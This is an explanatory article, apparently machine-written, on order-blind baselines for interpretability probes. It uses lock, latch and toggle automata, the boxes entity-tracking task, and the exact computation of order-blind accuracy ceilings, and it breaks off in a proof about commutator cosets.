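# Order-blind baselines for testing whether a model tracks state

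## Probes, hidden state and why chance is the wrong comparison

An order-blind baseline is a reference score for experiments that test whether a language model keeps track of a changing situation. Researchers give the model a series of events, such as logins and logouts, and train a small classifier to predict the resulting situation from the model's internal activations. Much of the classifier's accuracy may come from knowing which events occurred, regardless of their order. The baseline is the best accuracy that any method could reach from the events and their counts alone, so researchers can use it to judge how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on order.

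### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers, often several dozen, then computes a new list at each position from the previous list there and the lists at other positions in the text. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. In most language models, which predict text from left to right, the activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position. For example, the activations just after the fifth event in a log can reflect only the first five events. No one assigns meanings such as "logged in" to individual numbers in advance.

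Researchers use probes to look for such meanings in a trained model. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) describes the standard probe as a classifier that reads a property from the activations of a frozen model at a single step, where "frozen" means that training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Researchers collect sequences whose final state they know, run the model over each one, store the activations *h* at one layer and position, and fit the classifier on part of the collection. A linear probe, the most common kind, learns a list of weights *w*ₛ and a constant *b*ₛ for each possible state *s*, and predicts the state with the highest score *w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ. The result of the experiment is the probe's accuracy on the held-out sequences.

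Researchers came to treat this accuracy as evidence about the model in stages. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work in 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) stated the premise that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode the property in a useful way. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) stated the converse, that if a classifier can tell the tense of a sentence from the vector an encoder produced, the encoder is "storing readable tense information".

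Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, then extended the method from sentences to situations. They gave the language models BART and T5 instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and trained linear probes to predict what each beaker held afterwards, which the instructions did not state. They concluded from the probes' success rate that the models represent the changing state of the things described. Claims that a model "tracks" something usually rest on this kind of result.

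Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer can depend heavily on the comparison. In the beaker experiment, the probe on T5 got the full contents right for 75.5% of beakers. That is 43 points better than always guessing the most common final contents (32.4%), but only 13 points better than guessing that nothing had changed since the start (62.7%). Neither guess takes into account which instructions occurred.

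### Events, states and a small lock

An event is one step in a sequence that may change the state. The state is the fact about the world that the whole sequence determines and that the probe tries to predict. Reading events and combining them into a state are separate abilities, as Lee (2026) shows in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, using events that rearrange five items. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, answering without visible reasoning, gave the right arrangement in 296 of 299 trials after one event, but in only 2 of 299 after two. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters got 3 of 100 two-event trials right without visible reasoning, and 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. These results come from the models' answers rather than their activations, so a model could in principle hold a state that it fails to report.

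The simplest formal description of a changing state is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for every pair of current state and event. The running example is a two-failure lock. Its events are F (a failed login) and R (a reset), and its states are no failures, one failure, and locked. The account starts with no failures. The rule is as follows.

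- F moves the account from no failures to one failure, and from one failure to locked.
- R moves the account from one failure back to no failures, and changes nothing if there were none.
- Once the account is locked, neither event has any effect.

Two failures with no reset between them therefore lock the account for good. There are eight sequences of three events:

| Sequence | Events with their counts | Final state |
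|---|---|---|
| FFF | three F | locked |
| FFR | two F, one R | locked |
| RFF | two F, one R | locked |
| FRF | two F, one R | one failure |
| RRF | one F, two R | one failure |
| FRR | one F, two R | no failures |
| RFR | one F, two R | no failures |
| RRR | three R | no failures |

The middle column shows the bag, which is the events of a sequence and their counts, without their order. FFR, RFF and FRF have the same bag, but FRF leaves the account open because the reset falls between the two failures. An order-blind method is any predictor whose output depends only on the bag, so it gives the same answer for all three.

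Buono (2026), in *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes*, defines these notions formally. The profile of a sequence is the list of counts (*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ), one for each kind of event, so FFR has the profile (2, 1). An ordinary automaton reads one event at a time, while an order-blind automaton reads the whole profile at once. Buono proves that order-blind automata recognise exactly the sets of sequences that are closed under reordering, meaning that if a sequence belongs to the set, so does every rearrangement of it. Extra computing power does not let them recognise any other sets, because two sequences with the same profile are the same input to the machine.

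### Why beating chance says nothing about order

If all eight sequences are equally likely, always guessing one of the two most common states, "locked" or "no failures", is right for 3 sequences in 8, or 37.5%. A method that only counts failures, answering "locked" for two or more and "no failures" otherwise, is right for every sequence except FRF and RRF. It scores 6 in 8, or 75%, even though it never answers "one failure". A later section shows that no order-blind method does better on the lock. If a probe scored 70% on these sequences, a researcher who compared it only with the most-common-state guess would see a gain of more than 30 points and might well report that the model follows the logins. But a probe could reach that score even if the activations encoded only the number of failures.

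The same thing happens with real data as with the toy lock. Adi and colleagues tested sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, which discards word order. The task was to say which of two words came earlier in the sentence, with chance at 50%. The averaged vectors reached 70%. Some words tend to come before others in English, and when the researchers supplied only the two words, without the sentence vector, the score fell by only about three points. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, the score dropped to chance. Most of the twenty points above chance therefore reflected general patterns of English word order.

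Conneau and colleagues tested averaged word vectors on ten tasks. The vectors reached 89.1% on the tense of the main verb, against 50% for guessing. This is because the main verb had the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences, so a rough count of tenses was nearly enough. The same vectors scored 50.8% on spotting two swapped neighbouring words, where counting doesn't help.

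In the board game Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the board state from a model that had seen only lists of moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared these probes with a predictor that knew which player had placed each disc but never worked out any flips. The predictor reached 80%, compared with 46% for chance. The original linear probe reached 74%, which is well above chance but below a method that does not play out the game.

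Garg's predictor is similar to an order-blind baseline, but it uses slightly more information than a bag of moves because who placed a disc depends on whose turn it was. A low probe score can also reflect the choice of labels rather than a failure of the model. When the labels described each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, a linear probe on the model reached 99%, against 81% for the predictor without flips.

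### The logic of the control

If a probe scores higher than the best order-blind method on the same distribution of sequences, by more than sampling error can explain, then the activations differ between orderings of the same bag in a way that helps predict the state. Suppose instead that the activations held only the bag, so that FFR, RFF and FRF all produced the same activations. The probe's prediction would then depend only on the bag. That would make the probe itself an order-blind method, so it could not beat the best one, whether it was linear or a complex neural network.

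The probe has to read the activations at a single position. If it reads them at every event in sequence, it receives the order of events whether or not the model's activations encode it. Liu's results show how much this can matter. In stories about people who walk between rooms and carry objects, a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence read 42.0% of object locations correctly. A decoder that combined the same model's activations across successive sentences, and applied a fixed rule for carried objects, reached 97.3% without looking ahead in the story. The decoder did much of the tracking itself, and such a decoder could beat an order-blind baseline even if each sentence's activations held only that sentence's own event.

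The baseline addresses a different worry from the best-known control in probing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own ability to learn as well as on what the activations contain. Its control task gives inputs random labels that only the probe itself can learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the resulting measure, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe may have memorised its training data. But a probe on the lock could have high selectivity while reading only the number of failures, because that count really is in the activations.

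### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of probing results easily run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The activations carry some information about order.
- The activations carry the state.
- The model uses the state.

Beating the best order-blind method supports the claim that the activations carry information about order, but does not by itself show that they encode the state. For example, the activations might encode only the bag of the lock's events and the most recent event. A probe on them would outscore every order-blind method because it could tell RRF from FRR. However, it could not tell RFF, which locks the account, from FRF, which does not, because the two have the same bag and the same last event.

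Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a related gap in a real model, CodeLlama-13B. They gave it texts that described seven boxes and then objects being added, removed and moved, ending with an unfinished sentence about one box. At the last word, probes could accurately read which objects the text had mentioned. Probes for the contents of that box reached almost 90%, with chance at about 50%. Probes for where each mentioned object was, across all the boxes, stayed below 30%. This was consistently better than chance, about 12%, but the researchers still took it as evidence that the model does not keep a full record of the boxes at that point. I think they are right, because a probe can beat chance using only what occurred in the text, and it should do far better if the model held the whole state.

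Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, and cites experiments in which removing a readable property from the activations did not always do much harm to the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Li and colleagues did this with two texts, each of which emptied a different beaker. They copied the activations for the beaker emptied in one text over the corresponding activations in the other. T5 then generated next instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmodified texts.

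## Checking that the order of events matters in the task

An order-blind baseline is informative only if rearranging the events can change the state. Researchers can check this before running any model, because it depends only on the task's rules and on which sequences occur in the data. On the two-failure lock, for example, FFR and FRF contain the same events but end in different states. A sequence's events and their counts, ignoring order, form a bag, and a bag is ambiguous if different orders of its events lead to different final states. If a task has no ambiguous bags, the bag alone determines the answer. The order-blind ceiling, the highest accuracy any order-blind method can reach, is then 100%, and no probe can beat it.

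### Events that commute

Two events commute in a given state if applying them in either order leads to the same state. When the lock has no failures, F then R leaves it with no failures, while R then F leaves it with one, so F and R do not commute in that state. If every pair of events commutes in every state, order cannot affect the final state, because swapping neighbouring events can turn any order into any other and no swap changes the final state.

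For a small task, a researcher can take every reachable state and every pair of events, and check whether swapping the two events changes the resulting state. One pair for which it does is enough to give an ambiguous bag, which contains the pair and the events that lead to the state where the pair was tested. For a larger task, it is easier to write the rules as a program, shuffle some sequences and compare the final states.

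Whether order matters also depends on what the probe predicts and which orders occur in the data. If the probe predicts only whether the account is locked, the bag with one F and one R is no longer ambiguous, because neither FR nor RF locks the account. The bag with two Fs and one R is still ambiguous, because RFF has two failures in a row but FRF does not. If administrators reset accounts only after the last login attempt of the day, each bag occurs in a single order, so the counts determine the state even though F and R do not commute.

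### A toggle and a latch

In one example task, a switch starts in the off position, and each event is either a press or a wait. Each press flips the switch, so it is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. Counting the presses is enough to determine the final state, so the order-blind ceiling is 100%.

Suppose one model keeps a single bit and flips it at every press. Another keeps no running state, but counts the presses at the end and checks whether the total is odd. A probe could read the state perfectly from either model, and neither result would exceed the ceiling, so the control can never show that the first model keeps the bit. Probing after every event doesn't help, because the number of presses so far also determines the state at each point.

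Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can in principle use the counting strategy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves this for an idealised transformer that has to add up numbers modulo a prime *p*, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. For each value *r*, one part of the network counts how many inputs so far had that value. If the count is *c*ᵣ, later layers compute

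(1·*c*₁ + 2·*c*₂ + … + (*p* − 1)·*c*ₚ₋₁) mod *p*.

The toggle is the case *p* = 2, where a press counts as 1 and a wait as 0. Eight layers are enough for any prime, and no step uses the order of the inputs. The proof shows what a transformer could compute but doesn't establish what trained models learn.

In a latch, by contrast, order matters, but only the last event determines the final state. A login sets the state to "logged in" and a logout sets it to "logged out", whatever the state was before. Login then logout ends differently from logout then login, so the order-blind ceiling is below 100% (computed in the next section). But a probe that reads the activations at the last event could score 100% even if the model carried nothing forward from earlier events, so beating the ceiling on a latch is weak evidence that the model tracks state.

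The latch becomes a little harder if irrelevant events, such as page views, can follow the last login or logout, because the model then has to find the last relevant event. But the same paper shows that a single layer of an idealised transformer can look that event up, so the model still doesn't need to keep a running state.

The lock requires more than either of these, since RFF and FRF have the same counts and the same last event but leave it in different states. Adding a third event that switches a toggle off also makes its state depend on order. A press followed by "off" leaves the switch off, while the reverse order leaves it on. The state then depends on how many presses came after the last "off".

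### A task that looks sequential

Whether order matters is less obvious when the events are sentences about everyday objects. Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced a common test of this kind in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, after re-examining the beaker experiment of Li and colleagues. In 87.6% of that experiment's cases, the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty, and a reader can tell that a beaker is empty from a single instruction to drain it. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in only 3.1% of the others. Kim and Schuster also objected to the follow-up experiment, in which Li and colleagues copied activations from one text to another. The copied activations were always for a beaker that the text had drained, so they might reflect the word "drain" rather than the beaker's contents.

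The replacement is the task with seven boxes that Tang and colleagues later used. Each text lists up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, called the queried box. A program picks each operation at random from those possible at that point, so it never removes an object from a box that does not contain it. Kim and Schuster wanted a task in which no single word or phrase would reveal the state to a reader who ignored the earlier text and its order.

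They ruled out single words, but the order of the operations does not matter. This follows from the task's rules, not from an experiment. Let *x*(*o*, *b*) be 1 if object *o* is in box *b*, and 0 otherwise.

- Putting *o* into *b* adds 1 to *x*(*o*, *b*).
- Removing *o* from *b* subtracts 1 from *x*(*o*, *b*).
- Moving *o* from *a* to *b* subtracts 1 from *x*(*o*, *a*) and adds 1 to *x*(*o*, *b*).

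After all the operations,

final *x*(*o*, *b*) = initial *x*(*o*, *b*) + arrivals of *o* in *b* − departures of *o* from *b*.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so two legal texts with the same initial description and the same operations must end with the same contents in every box. There are no ambiguous bags, so an order-blind baseline could reach 100% accuracy.

For example, suppose a book starts in Box 1, and the text describes moves from Box 1 to Box 2, from Box 2 to Box 3, from Box 3 back to Box 1, and from Box 1 to Box 4. A person would probably follow the book from box to box, but the order of the moves isn't needed to find it. The sum for Box 1 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the sums for Boxes 2 and 3 are each 1 − 1 = 0, and the sum for Box 4 is 1, so the book is in Box 4.

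The derivation assumes that every operation is legal. If an operation could try to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it, with no effect, then order would matter. The hat would end up in the box if the removal came before the hat was put in, but not if it came after. The derivation also assumes that every operation names its object and its boxes, so that its effect on the sum does not depend on its position in the text.

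Kim and Schuster also made two versions of the task that break the second assumption. One adds an operation that moves all the contents of a box without listing them. Suppose Box 1 holds an apple, and the two operations are putting a book into Box 1 and moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 2. The book ends up in Box 2 if it goes in before the move, and in Box 1 if it goes in after. Both orders are legal, so the two operations form an ambiguous bag.

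The other version has objects such as a big brain and a small brain, and the text says only "the brain" when a box contains just one. Suppose the big brain is in Box 1, the small one is in Box 2, and "the brain" is moved four times: from 1 to 3, from 3 to 4, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 5. In this order, the big brain ends up in Box 4 and the small one in Box 5. Swapping the second and fourth moves puts the big brain in Box 5 and the small one in Box 4.

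These versions were also harder for the models. The language model T5 was nearly perfect after training on the original task, but slightly worse after training on either of the other versions, where almost all its mistakes were on examples with the new kinds of operation. This fits the derivation but does not isolate the effect of order, because the model also has to work out which objects the text refers to.

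Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, made a similar comparison between model architectures. They argue that when each state depends on the one before it, in a chain of *n* steps, a standard transformer needs at least log₂(*n* + 1) layers, because each layer can at most double how far back along the chain the model reaches. They built a modified layer that follows the whole chain at once. On a version of the boxes task in which every move was of the "contents" kind, a two-layer model with one modified layer got all the boxes right in 99.1% of tests, against 58.8% for a standard two-layer model and 97.0% for a standard five-layer model. On the default version, the standard five-layer model did better, at 84.6% against 70.6% for the modified model. Fagnou and colleagues suspect that the default version is too easy to show the benefit,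 because most of its sentences name the objects. A more exact reason, based on the sum, is that operations that name their objects don't form a chain, since each contributes to the total independently of the others.

The scores don't show this difference, since the standard models with two to five layers all did better on the version where order matters more. Fagnou and colleagues used 32 operations in every default text and between 1 and 31 in the other version, and they suggest that the long texts made the default version slow to learn. A low score therefore doesn't show that a task depends on order, so it is safer to check the task's rules.

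### How two models handle removed objects

Tang and colleagues studied the boxes task with named objects and legal operations, and concluded that language models solve a "fundamentally sequential task" with a strategy that is not sequential. Their claim about the strategy is well supported, but the derivation shows that this version of the task is not fundamentally sequential, because an order-blind strategy can solve it perfectly.

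Their probes for object locations scored below 30% in CodeLlama-13B. A linear probe can add and subtract, so it could have computed the locations itself if the activations had held the initial contents and a count of each operation in a form it could read. The low scores therefore suggest that the activations at the last word of the text did not hold the complete bag in such a form, let alone the order of events.

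The probes for the queried box scored almost 90%, which Tang and colleagues compared with a chance level of 50%. But most of the objects a text mentions are not in the queried box, so always answering "not in this box" would also score well. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. The probes clearly recover some information about the box, but much less than the 90% score suggests.

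Tang and colleagues also looked for signs of step-by-step processing inside the model. If the model applied the operations on the queried box one after another, the box's earlier contents should be most readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. They found no such progression. The model seemed to combine the relevant operations in parallel, as expected from a method that adds up contributions regardless of order. They suspect there is little reason for a model to work step by step when the text names every object, and they contrast this with small models that other researchers had trained on permutation tasks, which a later section covers.

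These results may not generalise far, because the models were not very good at the task under these conditions. The researchers ran the probes without giving the model any worked examples, and CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of non-empty boxes less than 30% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model whose probes gave similar results, got between 26% and 56% of all boxes right, depending on how many operations had affected the box. With two worked examples, it got 91% right after one operation. A model that does the task well might hold more of the state than these probes found.

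#### The removal tag

Tang and colleagues studied removal in the most detail. They compared the model's scores for possible next words in texts with and without a sentence that removed an object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the removed object's score rose the least, so it fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, the object also fell in the ranking, though by less, when the removal concerned a different box from the one in the query.

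The researchers suspected that the model marks a removed object with a tag that makes the model less likely to name that object later. To find the tag, they trained 700 probes, one for each combination of 100 objects and seven boxes. Each probe predicted whether the object was in the box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could detect a removal at both the object's word and the box's number.

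To find out which of these signals the model uses, the researchers erased the part of the activations that the probes were reading, one layer at a time, and let the model continue the text. Erasing it at the word for the object, in early layers, made the model name the removed object again, while erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore relies on a signal tied to the object alone, which seems to encode that the jar is gone rather than that it is gone from Box 2.

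This causes no errors in the original data because each object is in only one box at a time, so an object removed from its box isn't in any other. But the tag should cause errors in other kinds of text, and Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds to test this. In all of them, the object belongs in the answer. The last two columns show how often each model left it out.

| Text | Box in the query | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
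|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text removes "the hat" from Box 0, where there is none. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and later puts it into Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The researchers tried erasing the tag in the texts where the models had failed. When they used the best single layer for each kind of text in CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag brought back the hat in 66% of cases and the pill in 73%, but the peach in only 24%. They attribute the weaker result for the peach to the need to put the removal and the return in the right order.

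Knowing the order of events is sufficient to solve the problem but not necessary. For the peach, the sum for Box 1 is 1 − 1 = 0 and the sum for Box 0 is 0 + 1 = 1, so the peach is in Box 0. A count succeeds because the removal affects only the total for Box 1, and the later arrival adds to the total for Box 0. A tag, which is also order-blind, fails because it records only that a removal happened somewhere, and no later event cancels it.

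Separate counts for each box would give the right answer in all three kinds of text, so the 62% does not measure the effect of ignoring order, nor is the 1% evidence that the larger model keeps track of it. Llama-3.1-70B still left out the hat in 49% of cases and the pill in 27%, so it does not seem to keep such counts reliably either. It is unclear how it handles the peach so well.

### Algebraic classes and sensitivity

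Researchers who study state tracking often grade tasks by difficulty, and these grades might be used to choose a task for the control. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents the most detailed grading system, along with a benchmark called StateBench. The system has four classes, each of which includes the ones before it. The classes are easiest to understand as ways of changing a variable in a computer program.

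| Class | What a program may do | Example | Can order matter in the StateBench data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | set a variable once | x = 4, for good | no |
| Aperiodic | replace its value with a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 | yes |
| Soluble | compute its new value from its old one | x = x + 5 | yes |
| General finite | copy or swap values between variables | swap x and y | yes |

The definitions come from algebra and describe the effects of sequences of events. In an r-trivial task, roughly, the system can never return to a state it has left. In an aperiodic task, repeating the same sequence of events eventually stops making a difference. Formally, for every sequence *x* there is a number *n* such that *n* repetitions of *x* have the same effect as *n* + 1.

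The latch is aperiodic, because a second login in a row changes nothing. The lock is also aperiodic, because a third failure in a row has no effect beyond the second. But the lock is not r-trivial, because a failure followed by a reset returns the account to its earlier state. The toggle is not aperiodic, because every further press flips it again. It belongs to the soluble class, whose tasks need only latches and counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps. The general finite class adds tasks, such as rearranging five items in arbitrary ways, that need other components.

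These classes do not determine whether order matters. The toggle is in a higher class than the latch, but order matters only for the latch. The last column of the table follows from how the researchers made the data. They started with general finite sequences, which mixed swaps with assignments of fixed values, and changed the assignments to make matching sequences for the other classes. In the r-trivial data, every assignment to a variable repeats its initial value, so rearranging the assignments has no effect. In the aperiodic data, a variable keeps the last value assigned to it, so order matters. The soluble data contain additions, which commute with each other, but also assignments of fixed values, which do not commute with additions. For example, x = 4 followed by x = x + 5 gives 9, while the reverse order gives 4.

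The paper also measures each sequence's sensitivity, which is the share of steps at which changing a value could affect the final result. The median is 0.08 for both the r-trivial and the aperiodic data, 0.76 for the soluble data and 0.75 for the general finite data. Sensitivity, too, is different from dependence on order. A toggle has the highest possible sensitivity because replacing any press with a wait changes the final state, but the order of its events never matters. Order does matter for a latch, yet its sensitivity over 100 events is only 0.01 because only a change to the last event affects the final state. The r-trivial and aperiodic data have the same median sensitivity, but an order-blind method can solve only the r-trivial data perfectly.

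Sensitivity better predicts how hard a task is for a model. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic data, but fell to chance on the soluble and general finite data once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Small models trained directly on general finite sequences also did worse on the more sensitive ones.

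A researcher who picks a task because models do badly on it could therefore end up with a long toggle. The order-blind ceiling on that task is 100%, so even a perfect probe score is no evidence that the model tracks order. The soluble data in StateBench avoid this by mixing additions with fixed values, which makes order matter, just as adding an "off" event does for a toggle.

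## Computing the order-blind ceiling exactly

Researchers who write the program that generates their test sequences know how likely each sequence is, so they can compute the order-blind ceiling exactly before they run a model or train a probe. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for the two-failure lock and a short program for most tasks with few event types.

### The formula and its proof

Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that a test sequence has the bag *m*, and let *P*(*s* | *m*) be the probability that a sequence with that bag ends in state *s*. The ceiling *C* is the probability of the likeliest state given the bag, averaged over bags:

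*C* = Σₘ *P*(*m*) · maxₛ *P*(*s* | *m*)

The proof that no order-blind method can exceed *C* is short. Suppose that a method, given the bag *m*, answers *s* with probability *r*(*s* | *m*). If it never randomises, one of these probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0. The method's answer depends on nothing but the bag and perhaps a coin flip, so its accuracy on sequences with that bag is

Σₛ *r*(*s* | *m*) · *P*(*s* | *m*).

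This is a weighted average of the numbers *P*(*s* | *m*), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Its average over all bags is therefore at most *C*. A method that always answers with the most likely state for the bag reaches *C*.

Randomising usually lowers a method's accuracy. Of the three orderings of two Fs and one R, two lock the account, so always answering "locked" is right for 2/3 of them. A method that answered "locked" with probability 2/3 and "one failure" with probability 1/3 would be right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

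The proof uses only the test sequences, so training an order-blind probe on different sequences may lower its score but cannot raise it above the ceiling.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, give the same formula for events that rearrange things reversibly. Security researchers also use it to measure how much a system's output reveals about a secret. *Bayes Security* (2020) describes the quantity as an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Here the state is the secret and the bag is the output. For numerical rather than categorical states, Garg proves the corresponding result for *R*², the share of variance that a prediction explains. The best answer is then the average state given the bag instead of the most likely state.

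### The lock and the latch by hand

With three events and all eight sequences equally likely, the lock has four bags.

| Bag | Orderings | Likeliest final state | Orderings that end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| three F | 1 | locked | 1 |
| two F, one R | 3 | locked | 2 |
| one F, two R | 3 | no failures | 2 |
| three R | 1 | no failures | 1 |

The best order-blind method is right for 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 of the 8 sequences, so the ceiling is 75%. Therefore, no order-blind method can beat the one that only counts failures. On the six sequences with ambiguous bags, the ceiling is 4/6, or about 67%.

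The ceiling over all three-event sequences depends on how common failures are. If each event is independently a failure with probability *p*, the ceiling is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is 75% when *p* is 1/2 and 84% when *p* is 1/5. The ceiling on ambiguous bags stays at 2/3, because *p* affects how often each bag occurs but not how its orderings divide between states.

Suppose the latch receives four events, each equally likely to be a login or a logout. The last event determines the state, and each of the four events in a bag is equally likely to come last. A bag with three logins and one logout therefore ends "logged in" in three of its four orderings.

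| Logins in the bag | Orderings | Orderings that end in the likeliest state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling is 11/16 (about 69%) overall and 9/14 (about 64%) on the ambiguous bags. Both are well above the 50% a researcher might expect from two equally common states, because the more frequent event in a bag is more likely to come last. The advantage shrinks slowly as sequences get longer, and the ceiling is still 58.8% with 20 fair events.

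### Counting orderings without listing them

Listing every sequence becomes impractical as sequences get longer. With 4 types of event, there are 4²⁰ sequences of 20 events, or about 1.1 trillion, but only 1,771 bags of that size. For each bag, a researcher needs only to count how many orderings end in each state.

Call this number *N*(*m*, *q*) for the bag *m* and the state *q*. Every ordering has exactly one last event. Removing it leaves an ordering of a smaller bag, which ends in some state *p* that the last event turns into *q*. So

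*N*(*m*, *q*) = Σₐ Σₚ *N*(*m* − *a*, *p*),

where *a* runs over the types of event in the bag, *m* − *a* is the bag with one *a* fewer, and *p* runs over the states that *a* sends to *q*. The calculation starts from the empty bag, which has one ordering (the empty one) for the starting state and none for any other. A program then fills in a table for bags of one event, two events and so on.

On the lock, for example, take the bag of two Fs and one R and the state "locked".

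- If F comes last, the smaller bag is one F and one R. F leads to "locked" from "one failure" and from "locked". One ordering of the smaller bag, RF, ends in "one failure" and none ends in "locked", so this case contributes 1.
- If R comes last, the smaller bag is two Fs. R leads to "locked" only from "locked", and the single ordering FF ends there, so this case also contributes 1.

The total is 2, for the sequences RFF and FFR.

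If all sequences are equally likely, the ceiling is the sum over bags of the largest *N*(*m*, *q*), divided by the number of sequences. Otherwise, the program divides each bag's largest *N*(*m*, *q*) by the number of orderings of that bag to get the probability of the most likely state, then weights this probability by *P*(*m*) and sums over bags.

With 20 events, 4 event types and 6 states, the table covers 10,626 bags of up to 20 events. For each bag, the program considers 4 possible last events and 6 possible earlier states, so it takes 10,626 × 4 × 6, or about 255,000 steps. An ordinary computer does this in well under a second.

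The number of event types matters far more than the length. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016) studied this counting problem for finite automata in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*. When the number of event types is fixed, an algorithm only needs to store the current state and the counts so far, as the table does. When the number of types can grow, they prove that the problem is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. A related method in *Weakly-unambiguous Parikh automata and their link to holonomic series* (2025) has the same weakness, since its running time grows exponentially with the number of quantities it counts.

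Researchers can often shrink the table by leaving out events that never change the state, such as page views. This works if all orderings of a bag are equally likely, because the number of these events is then unrelated to the order of the others. If many event types remain, researchers can estimate the ceiling from samples, as the next section explains, or look for structure in the events.

### When some orderings are likelier than others

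Counting orderings gives the right probabilities only if all orderings of a bag are equally likely. This holds if the program draws each event independently with fixed probabilities, even unequal ones, because the probability of each ordering is then a product of the same numbers. It also holds if each session has its own failure rate that stays constant within the session. It does not hold if failures come in bursts, if resets become more common towards the end, or if the program chooses only among events that are legal in the current state.

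Ignoring this can produce a false positive. Suppose the first of three lock events is equally likely to be F or R, and each later event repeats the one before it with probability 3/4. The probabilities, in units of 1/32, are as follows.

| Bag | Orderings and their probabilities (out of 32) | Best answer | Probability of being right (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| three F | FFF 9 | locked | 9 |
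| two F, one R | FFR 3, RFF 3, FRF 1 | locked | 6 |
| one F, two R | FRR 3, RFR 1, RRF 3 | no failures | 4 |
| three R | RRR 9 | no failures | 9 |

The true ceiling is 28/32, or 87.5%. A researcher who assumed that all eight sequences were equally likely would calculate a ceiling of 75%, and could then take an order-blind probe's score of 87% as strong evidence that the activations carry order.

To correct for this, the program adds up probabilities instead of counting orderings. Let *W*(*m*, *q*) be the probability that a sequence has the bag *m* and ends in *q*. Then

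*W*(*m*, *q*) = Σₐ Σₚ *W*(*m* − *a*, *p*) · *g*(*a* | *p*),

where *g*(*a* | *p*) is the probability that the next event is *a* when the current state is *p*. The ceiling is the sum over bags of the largest *W*(*m*, *q*). This version handles programs that choose only legal events, at no extra cost. It also handles probabilities that change with position, because the size of the smaller bag shows how many events have already happened.

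If the probability of an event depends on the event before it, as in the example with repeats, the table must also record the last event of each ordering. This multiplies the work by the number of event types, so the calculation with 20 events grows from about 255,000 steps to about a million. The program has to sum the entries over all last events before it chooses the likeliest state for a bag. If it chose a state for each last event separately, it would compute the higher ceiling of a method that knows the last event.

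### A bound for events that can be undone

The table is too large to build for some common test tasks. Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, and if each rearrangement is a type of event, there are more than 10¹⁴ bags of up to ten events. But the structure of rearrangements gives a lower bound on the ceiling without any counting.

Suppose that every event can be undone and that the state is the combined effect of all the events so far. Together with their combinations, such events form what mathematicians call a group. Write *xy* for *x* followed by *y*, and *x*⁻¹ for the event that undoes *x*. The commutator of *x* and *y* is

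[*x*, *y*] = *xyx*⁻¹*y*⁻¹.

The commutator of *x* and *y* has no overall effect if they commute, and otherwise it measures how much their order matters. The commutators and all their combinations form the commutator subgroup *K*. A coset of *K* is the set of states reached by applying each member of *K* followed by the same fixed rearrangement, so every coset has as many members as *K*.

All orderings of a bag lead to states in a single coset. To prove this, take a sequence in which *x* and *y* are neighbours, with *u* standing for everything before them and *v* for everything after. Since [*x*, *y*]*yx* = *xy*,

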